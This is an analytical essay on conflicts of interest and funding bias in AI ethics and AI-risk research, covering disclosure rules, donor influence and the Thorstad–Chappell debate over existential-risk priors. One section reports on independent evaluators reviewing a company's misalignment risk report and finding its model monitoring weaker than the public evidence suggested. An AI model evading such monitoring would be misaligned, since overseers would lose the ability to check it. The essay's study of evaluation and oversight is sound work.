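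The figures measure ties to companies, which don't by themselves show bias. One joint paper with a Microsoft employee is enough to count, and researchers who study misinformation may have sought out the companies because they needed data. But the finding about disclosure holds whether or not the ties cause bias, and it shows that readers of leading journals often lack the information they would need to decide whether to trust a paper less because of such ties.

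### The 2026 open letter to philosophy journals

In July 2026 O'Connor and Craig Callender, both philosophers of science, raised the issue in their own discipline with an open letter. *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, their blog post introducing the letter, describes a "tobacco strategy" of influencing research by means that break no academic rules. They say technology companies now pay for a good deal of work in AI ethics through labs, centres, fellowships and consulting. They leave open whether the companies have captured the field.

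An open letter, excerpted by Leiter in *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest*, asks all philosophy journals to make authors disclose any potential conflict that "would reasonably appear to relate to their research". This covers jobs, consultancies, grants and investments, as well as unpaid ties such as past affiliations, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies. According to the journalist 许 (2026), in *哲学家呼吁学科期刊披露作者行业利益关系*, the letter also asks journals to give authors a standard checklist, publish the answers with each paper, add disclosures to papers already in print, and correct or retract papers where necessary if authors failed to disclose.

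The letter had more than 150 signatures in the week of its release and more than 200 by 12 July. The signatories include Naomi Oreskes, a historian known for her work on how industries manufactured doubt about tobacco and climate change.

At least one leading journal has since changed its rules. A comment under O'Connor and Callender's post said that the editors of *The Journal of Philosophy* would consider the letter before they reopened submissions. The journal's guidelines for the reopening on 17 August require statements of any funding and potential conflicts of interest. Neither requirement appears in its *Memo to Authors* (2024). The timing suggests that the letter prompted the change, but the new guidelines do not mention it.

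O'Connor and Callender exaggerate a little when they call philosophy's disclosure norms "basically non-existent". Cambridge University Press's *Publishing ethics* page for *Philosophy of Science* requires authors to disclose all restricted funding from the past 36 months, whether or not it supported the paper. The *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*'s *Publication Ethics and Policies* also requires authors to disclose financial and other conflicts of interest.

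### Kumar's reply

In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Victor Kumar grants that industry money cannot make a sound argument unsound, but says that it can still distort inquiry. A philosopher with industry ties may ignore an important question, spend pages on a weak objection and a sentence on a strong one, or draw a stronger conclusion than a fair-minded author would. Readers can check the argument they are given, but they may never think of a question that the author left out.

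Kumar objects to three details: the disclosure of personal relationships, disclosures for old papers, and retraction as a penalty. His main objection is that the literature is skewed against AI. He says most work in AI ethics is critical of AI, and that such work helps careers because journals prefer criticism to praise and funders give grants for finding ethical problems. Academics also have personal reasons to dislike AI, which has disrupted their teaching and may lower their status. He cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's remark that asking academics about AI is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. On this view, a few philosophers with industry money make the literature slightly less lopsided.

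Kumar makes a similar argument about foundations. The Mellon Foundation, the dominant funder of the humanities in the United States, decided in 2020 to put social justice first in all its grants, and he thinks the case for disclosure applies far more strongly to Mellon than to Google. Ciurria (2025) argues that money from the Koch network of conservative and libertarian donors biases philosophers towards free-market views, much as gifts from drug companies bias doctors. The letter's disclosure rule would cover all of these donors, as well as philanthropic money for work on AI. For example, *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (Weinberg 2026) reports that the foundation Good Ventures gave $5.3 million to a research group at the London School of Economics.

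Kumar is right that critics of AI have stakes too, but he supports his claim about the balance of the literature with a list of topics rather than a count. Readers already know that philosophy professors need publications and dislike marking essays written by chatbots, so they can allow for those interests, but not for a consulting contract they have never heard about.

Callender replied that a biased minority can do great damage even if most of a literature is sound. He pointed out that public and non-profit sources provided most of the money for the research linking tobacco to lung cancer, yet the industry's strategy still worked. A handful of scientists, among them the physicist Fred Singer, also had an outsized effect on climate policy. This is a good answer to the argument from balance, because a legislator who wants a reason to delay needs only one credentialed expert to cite. But it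 shows only that a small group could mislead the public about AI, not that any philosopher is doing so. Kumar answered that professional and social incentives still distort philosophy more, and in the opposite direction.

He also asked why, if AI companies are as harmful as tobacco companies, philosophers should stop at disclosure. He fears they won't, and that disclosures will become a list of people to shun. Callender told Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, that he and O'Connor were advocating only transparency. He cited the University of California as a middle course, since it can accept tobacco money but doing so triggers a special review.

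### Where disclosure should stop

Patrick Lin, a philosopher who works on technology ethics, signed the letter but asked what else its reasoning would require, since the aim of helping readers spot motivated reasoning would also support disclosing religion, political affiliation and even voting record. Lin noted that *Science* already asks for disclosure of personal beliefs that might interfere with unbiased publication. O'Connor replied that industry is different because companies often get involved in research to protect a dangerous product. Lin answered that churches and political parties sometimes do much the same. Callender said he saw no fixed line between what should and should not be disclosed, and expected each field to keep weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

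The question matters for AI risk because many of the alleged biases in that dispute come from belief and community. A philosopher may be a longtermist without receiving anything for it. Required disclosure could sensibly be limited to relationships in which someone else could reward or punish the author for a conclusion. It would then cover employers, funders and companies that provide access to their models, but not convictions. Convictions can bias people just as badly, but they often show in the writing, and having to list them would expose authors to the sort of sanctions that Kumar fears.

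Disclosure can also backfire, as a *PLoS Medicine* editorial warned, according to Williams in *Dangers of Disclosure*. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, demonstrated one way this can happen. Volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high, and they exaggerated more if they had to disclose this, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

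### Which way companies' interests point on AI risk

People on each side of the dispute over AI risk say that AI companies' interests favour the other side, whereas it was obvious which conclusion tobacco companies wanted.

Some critics think that warnings about AI risk serve the interests of AI companies. Kumar suggests that companies may fund research on existential risk from AI because it makes their technology seem world-historically powerful. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would hurt its competitors. One of Anthropic's positions in 2026 fits this suspicion fairly well. Willison (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which is training a model on the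 outputs of someone else's model. Such a crackdown would protect Anthropic's business whether or not the danger is real. Amodei also wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run.

Others think companies gain more by playing down the risk. In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter saying that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* reports. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation by demanding more evidence first, and that similar demands could delay AI regulation. They also report undisclosed affiliations among people in the debate. In August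 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among those backing Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

The spending is better evidence of what those backers want than any theory about hype, because people who expected to profit from strict rules would be unlikely to pay so much to prevent them. But AI companies' interests differ. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a transparency law for the most advanced AI. The law's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it costs Anthropic something and does little to keep out small rivals. This makes Sacks's explanation less plausible in that case.

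Whether a statement serves a company's interests also depends on exactly what it says. Saying that AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous may attract investors. It is much harder to explain as advertising a company's statement that its own safeguards are inadequate, so the conflict of interest gives less reason to doubt it. Sometimes it remains unclear whether a statement serves the speaker's interests. Willison reports that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026. Many such employees own shares in their companies and could lose money if development slowed. But if every company slowed down together, the leading companies might keep their lead at lower cost.

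### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

The companies with the largest stake in AI risk also hold much of the evidence about it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the situation in the technology industry to one in which only oil companies had the data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. Outside evaluators can help, but they depend on the companies for access.

On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations. The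 evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay could matter a good deal if the company releases the model before the report appears.

METR's review of part of Anthropic's risk report, published on 20 October 2026, shows what this kind of access can add. Anthropic had said that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

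METR also has interests that could bias it. It has a reason to be gentle because it needs the companies' goodwill to keep its access, but it also has a reason to be alarmed because its field would matter less if AI turned out to be safe. METR agreed that the risk was low but also made criticisms, so neither interest explains the whole review. Readers still have to take part of the review on trust, because examples withheld from the public led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public evidence would have overrated the monitoring, however carefully they read it.

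## Thorstad and Chappell on funding, bias and existential-risk arguments

People worry about the influence of wealthy donors as well as that of AI companies. A few such donors, most of them connected to effective altruism, pay for much of the independent research and campaigning on AI risk. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued since 2023 that effective altruist money distorts what people study and believe. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks such criticism distracts from the arguments that matter.

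Thorstad works at Vanderbilt University and was previously a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which received some funding from the donors he now criticises. He describes academic papers as his main work and his blog, *Reflective Altruism*, as outreach. Most of his remarks about money and bias are on the blog.

### Three ways money could distort research

In April 2023 Thorstad began a series of posts on "epistemics", effective altruists' word for the practices that shape what a community believes. He argued that money distorts research in three ways. It buys prestige, because an institute at Oxford or a sponsored symposium at a machine-learning conference makes a topic look more respectable. It changes what people study, because research-only jobs attract scholars who would rather have worked on something else. And it skews opinions, sometimes because scholars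 want to please a funder and also because funders seek out work they already agree with. His examples include $100,000 in prizes for papers at one symposium and $1.5 million for short arguments about AI risk.

Funding can skew opinion in the way industrial selection does, shifting the balance of published views without changing anyone's mind. Thorstad offered all this as a preview, not a full defence. He gave examples of spending but didn't measure its effects, and nobody seems to have compared funded and unfunded work on AI risk as Cochrane compared drug trials. Even without such a measurement, bought prestige is a problem for non-experts. Goldman's novice relies on credentials and on agreement among experts, and both are weaker evidence if a donor paid for the institute and chose its field.

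Thorstad also complains that effective altruists publish too much on blogs and forums, where no referee can stop a bad argument. When Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, commissioned reviews of its own reports, it tended to tell authors who the reviewers were, which gave reviewers who wanted to stay on good terms with the foundation a reason to be kind. As evidence that ordinary peer review works better, Thorstad cites studies in which papers that referees liked later received more citations. That is weak evidence of accuracy, since mistaken papers can also be widely cited. He admits that his own posts take about four hours each and that nobody vets them.

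His last complaint is that people defer to a few celebrities, Yudkowsky among them, more than their records deserve. If many people simply follow these celebrities, the followers' agreement adds little evidence, as with Goldman's guru.

### How much money there is, and whose

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given away about $7 billion and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, out of a total of more than $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It also funds AI governance, but much of its money goes to causes unrelated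 to AI. In November 2026, Reid (2026) reported in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that it had committed $4.5 billion over three years to programmes recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates work on global health.

Critics of AI safety point to these donors too. Fortune (2025) reports that, by the count of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and a few others have spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI. David Sacks cited her research when he argued that public distrust of AI is manufactured. Her total shows that donors have paid for a lot of research and advocacy, but not that the advocacy caused the distrust or that the distrust is misplaced.

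A donor's stake also differs from a drug company's. Moskovitz doesn't earn anything when researchers find AI dangerous, and Coefficient could move its AI money to malaria if it stopped believing in the risk. Grant recipients have more to lose. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that such organisations would not exist without philanthropy.

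Some of the donors also have money in AI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of Tallinn and Moskovitz depend heavily on it. Anthropic has now gone public, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives, though Berger denies that it is "the Anthropic Foundation". Such donors have a financial reason to favour the view that AI is dangerous enough to need expensive research but safe enough to keep building. If their money biases the field, it may bias it against calls to halt AI as well as against people who dismiss the risk. This is a guess based on incentives, but it is no more speculative than the usual assumption that safety funding simply promotes alarm about AI.

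### The exchange of November 2024

Thorstad's post *Billionaire philanthropy (Part 7)* compared today's philanthropists with those of ancient Rome and America's Gilded Age. He argued that philanthropists find it hard to criticise the systems that made them rich. Jacobine (2024) shared the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it started an argument about when a charge of bias is fair. The argument was about philanthropy and capitalism and did not deal directly with AI risk, but the same charge and replies come up in the dispute over AI risk.

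Chappell was annoyed by Thorstad's passage on the institutional critique, the objection that effective altruists neglect the political and economic institutions behind the problems they try to solve. Thorstad granted that effective altruists had answered this critique in detail, but found much of their response unsympathetic. He suggested that their "social and financial position" might partly explain this. He added that they are not greedy, and that most people find it hard to think ill of institutions that raised them up.

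This could well be true of some people. But effective altruists might also have rejected the critique because they found it unconvincing, and they had published their reasons. Thorstad's explanation is only needed if those reasons are bad, which he doesn't try to show in the passage.

Chappell made roughly this objection. He said he had never seen the critics propose a particular policy and give evidence for it. It seemed to him that they assumed anti-capitalist politics is obviously correct, then looked for a psychological explanation of why anyone would disagree. He proposed a rule that people should argue the first-order issues before accusing each other of bias. This is close to what people in these circles call decoupling, which means considering a claim apart from who makes it and what it might be used to support. Thorstad discusses decoupling in another post in his series.

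Jason, a commenter, suggested that "conflict of interest" would be a kinder term than bias, and pointed out that critics don't normally have to prove that a conflict changed anyone's decision. Chappell answered that such a norm would make intellectual progress impossible. He told a matching story about Thorstad, in which Thorstad would face heavy pressure to disparage billionaires, whatever good they did, because he is a humanities professor whose colleagues admire the far left.

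The story works as a parody because anyone can make up a similar one about anyone, and it should barely change a reader's mind. But Chappell's prediction is too pessimistic. Medical journals publish authors' conflicts of interest, and medicine still makes progress. A disclosed payment is also stronger evidence than a guess about what someone's colleagues would think.

Jason then set out a continuum from chess to politics. In chess, every move is on the board and a critic can judge the moves themselves. In politics, conflicts of interest matter a lot, because a politician may vote on classified information and for reasons that are hard to explain in public. Jason put philosophy near the chess end and billionaire philanthropy somewhere in the middle. Outsiders could not fully judge, for example, whether Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation had been wise to put tens of millions of dollars into the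 Centre for Effective Altruism and related projects. Any single billionaire's conflict of interest did not worry Jason much, but Jason took the conflicts of billionaires as a class more seriously, and would be just as wary if university professors controlled the money.

Jason's continuum is a good guide to how much a conflict of interest should matter, but it doesn't justify the remark that started the argument. It supports suspicion of donors, because outsiders can only partly check their decisions. The replies to the institutional critique are published arguments, which readers can check for themselves, so they belong near the chess end of the continuum. Chappell added that the critique itself appears in academic philosophy, so philosophers should hold it to their usual standards.

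A claim's place on the continuum also depends on who is judging it. A technical paper may be like chess to a specialist and more like politics to a reader who can't follow the proofs. Chappell's rule suits the specialist, but the other reader can't settle the first-order issues first and has to decide whom to trust in the meantime.

Another commenter, David Mathers, noted that Open Philanthropy had funded work against mass incarceration and some left-leaning economic policy when effective altruists were not particularly interested in either. He guessed that the donors had pulled the movement to the left on several issues. He was recalling a handful of grants from memory, but they are the right kind of evidence for a dispute about donor bias, and they count against Thorstad's account.

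### The hypnotist

Chappell's impatience with explanations of why people believe things has a basis in his philosophical work. In *Knowing What Matters* (2017), he discusses Derek Parfit's case of a hypnotist who flips a coin to decide whether to make us believe that incest between siblings is wrong or that it is not wrong. As a result, we believe that it is wrong. Parfit says that if we discovered this, we could not justifiably assume that our belief was true. Chappell replies that we could not justifiably assume this before the discovery either. He says that what matters is whether good reasons support the belief, and that Parfit commits the genetic fallacy by treating its origin as a ground for doubt.

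If hypnosis is the belief's only support, the charge is too harsh, because the belief is then as unjustified as the inspector's coin-flip belief about the bridge. But Chappell has a deeper argument. Philosophical truths don't cause anything, so the wrongness of an act can't cause people to believe it is wrong. Every moral belief therefore has a causal explanation unrelated to its truth. If that were enough to debunk a belief, we would have to give up all our moral beliefs, including the belief that pain is bad.

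Even if this is right about ethics, it doesn't protect forecasts about AI. Facts about machines do have effects, so people can base their beliefs on what they observe. If someone would believe that AI is dangerous however the machines behaved, their testimony would be no better evidence than the paid spokesman's.

Berger describes changing his mind about AI in response to evidence. In Coefficient Giving's letter, he writes that he was initially sceptical of his colleagues' work on AI. For several years he half expected progress to slow, but it did not, and he came to see fast progress as the default. As chief executive, he has an interest in defending his foundation's bets, but the measurements of AI progress he mentions are public.

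### Suspicious judgment calls

Debunking arguments have more chance against the values behind longtermism than against forecasts. *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, a short essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries one out on the belief that reducing existential risk makes the long-term future better. Its argument has four steps:

1. To know whether humanity's survival is good in the very long run, someone would have to weigh a huge number of uncertain considerations, including some that nobody has thought of yet.
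2. No argument settles how to weigh them, so two well-informed people could disagree purely because they make different judgment calls.
3. Evolution may have favoured optimistic judgment calls because optimists had more children, whether or not the optimism was correct.
4. If that is where the judgment calls come from, they give us no good reason to be optimistic.

The essay denies that this is a genetic fallacy, because judgment calls decide the matter when the arguments don't settle it. It also notes that undermining optimism would not show that extinction is good. Both points are correct, so the argument depends on the third step.

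A commenter called Cody replied that it is easy to invent an evolutionary story for almost any belief. Pessimism about the far future might lead people to look after their own families instead, and having no view would save mental effort. Many people also see no particular reason to create extra happy lives, which would be odd if evolution had made us favour a bigger future. The author answered that optimism still seems better for survival and reproduction than wanting a smaller future. Cody was not convinced, since someone devoted to preventing extinction might be too busy to have children, and nobody had shown that such beliefs are heritable.

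Cody has the stronger argument. The essay gives a possible cause of the belief but little evidence that it is the actual cause. Critics who attribute belief in AI risk to grants likewise need evidence that people hold the belief because of the money.

Chappell replied more broadly that all reasoning depends on judgment calls, so refusing to trust them leads to doubting everything, even that the external world exists. He considers it good judgment to think it would be bad if everyone died. But when the author pressed him, he conceded that there is probably no neutral way to show whose starting points are more credible, and that being right about them involves some luck.

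### The nontrivial probability gambit

In much of his work on existential risk, Thorstad examines whether the arguments succeed and says little about the source of the claims. For example, he has written a paper against the singularity hypothesis, although evidence that AI is speeding up AI research has grown since. His best-known target is the time of perils hypothesis, according to which existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

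The reason this matters so much is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction in every century, for ever. Humanity can then expect to survive 4 more centuries on average. If someone removed this century's risk entirely, the average would rise to 5, so the gain is a single century. Now suppose instead that the risk is 20% this century and 0.002% in each later one. Removing this century's risk then raises the average from about 40,000 centuries to 50,000, a gain of 10,000. How much a longtermist should care about existential risk therefore depends on the probability of the time of perils:

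| Probability of the time of perils | Expected gain from removing this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 century |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.01 centuries |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 centuries |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 centuries |
| 1 in 100 | 101 centuries |

These figures are illustrative and treat every century as equally valuable. If populations grow, the gains could be far larger.

Chappell had used this kind of reasoning against Thorstad, who called the time of perils "probably false" in an academic paper and took this to count against the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk. Chappell objected that a 1% chance would be enough to keep the stakes high, and the last row of the table supports this. Thorstad replied in December 2025 in *Epistemics (Part 10)* and called this move the nontrivial probability gambit. When someone challenges a large claim about the future, its defender offers no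 new evidence but says that even a small probability would be enough. Thorstad also quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who supposes a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10^52 happy people. On that basis, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 would be worth 10^28 lives.

Thorstad's main objection is that anyone could make the same argument for any story about the far future. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and says he might give it a probability below 10^-100. Most detailed stories about the far future must have tiny probabilities, because at most one of any set of competing stories can be true. The time of perils combines the claims that the risk is high now, that it will fall within a few centuries to a ten-thousandth or less of its present level, and that it will stay there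 for perhaps a million years or more. Thorstad also warns that a longtermist who makes this kind of argument three times, at 1% each, divides the value of the project by a million.

Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread him, saying he had used the 1% to illustrate how expected value works. He has a point, but he also wrote that the hypothesis "can (and should)" affect our judgments, which assumes that its probability is not negligible. Thorstad (2025) answered that his academic readers already know that uncertainty matters and prefer to choose their own probabilities. Mathers rechecked the paper and agreed that it did not make Chappell's point clearly, though he doubted that Thorstad had misunderstood it.

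The gambit is also relevant to the funding. Berger told Smith that part of the original case for AI safety was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Many people who worry about AI don't need the gambit, because they think the probability is high or care mainly about people alive today.

### Can a source's bias settle a dispute over priors?

The remaining disagreement was about priors, the probabilities people start with before they look at the evidence. Thorstad wants extended argument before anyone gives a large and implausible claim a non-negligible probability. Chappell replied that people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible, and that treating one's own priors as the default while demanding that everyone else argue for theirs is "just stacking the deck". He finds some of Thorstad's assumptions very implausible, such as the assumption that people could not possibly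 settle other star systems within two thousand years.

Each of them is right to object to the other's shortcut. Saying "1%" is not evidence, but a probability of 10^-100 is an extraordinarily confident claim and needs a defence too. Mathers provided some of what Thorstad had asked for. He pointed out that the time of carols is absurdly specific, whereas risk could fall in many ways. People also want to avoid disasters and will probably keep trying to, while hardly anyone wants endless carols. These reasons make the time of perils much more likely than the time of carols, but they don't show that the probability of the time of perils is as high as 1%.

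Facts about sources might seem especially useful when a belief is a bare prior rather than the conclusion of an argument, because a reader then has little to examine except the person who holds it. *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* quotes the philosopher Guy Kahane, who says that a belief's origin matters most when there are no more reasons to consider.

Both sides' priors have suspicious origins. Longtermists may have picked up theirs in a community that pays people to work on existential risk. Academic philosophers face pressures too. Thorstad reports that a journal editor rejected one of his papers criticising arguments about power-seeking AI, partly because the editor worried that a rebuttal would "lend legitimacy" to those arguments. Thorstad recommends peer review to effective altruists, but in this case the editor rejected a critic of theirs partly for a reason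 unrelated to the paper's quality. He also says that almost all his readers have less confidence than he does in the claims he criticises. Mathers questioned the strength of the evidence for this, given how often leading journals publish work on longtermism.

Heavily discounting one side's estimate may not change the conclusion. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to a longtermist who gives the time of perils a 1% probability and a sceptic who gives it one in a million. The average is about 0.5%, and the expected gain is about 51 centuries. If the reader then decides that money has badly biased the longtermist and cuts that weight from a half to a tenth, the average is still about 0.1% and the gain is 11 centuries. Thorstad could fairly object that averaging repeats the gambit, since whoever names the biggest number always dominates the result. But that objection is to the averaging, and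 it would be just as strong if nobody had ever paid a longtermist. To get the probability close to zero, a sceptic needs reasons to think that the risk won't fall so far or stay low for so long.
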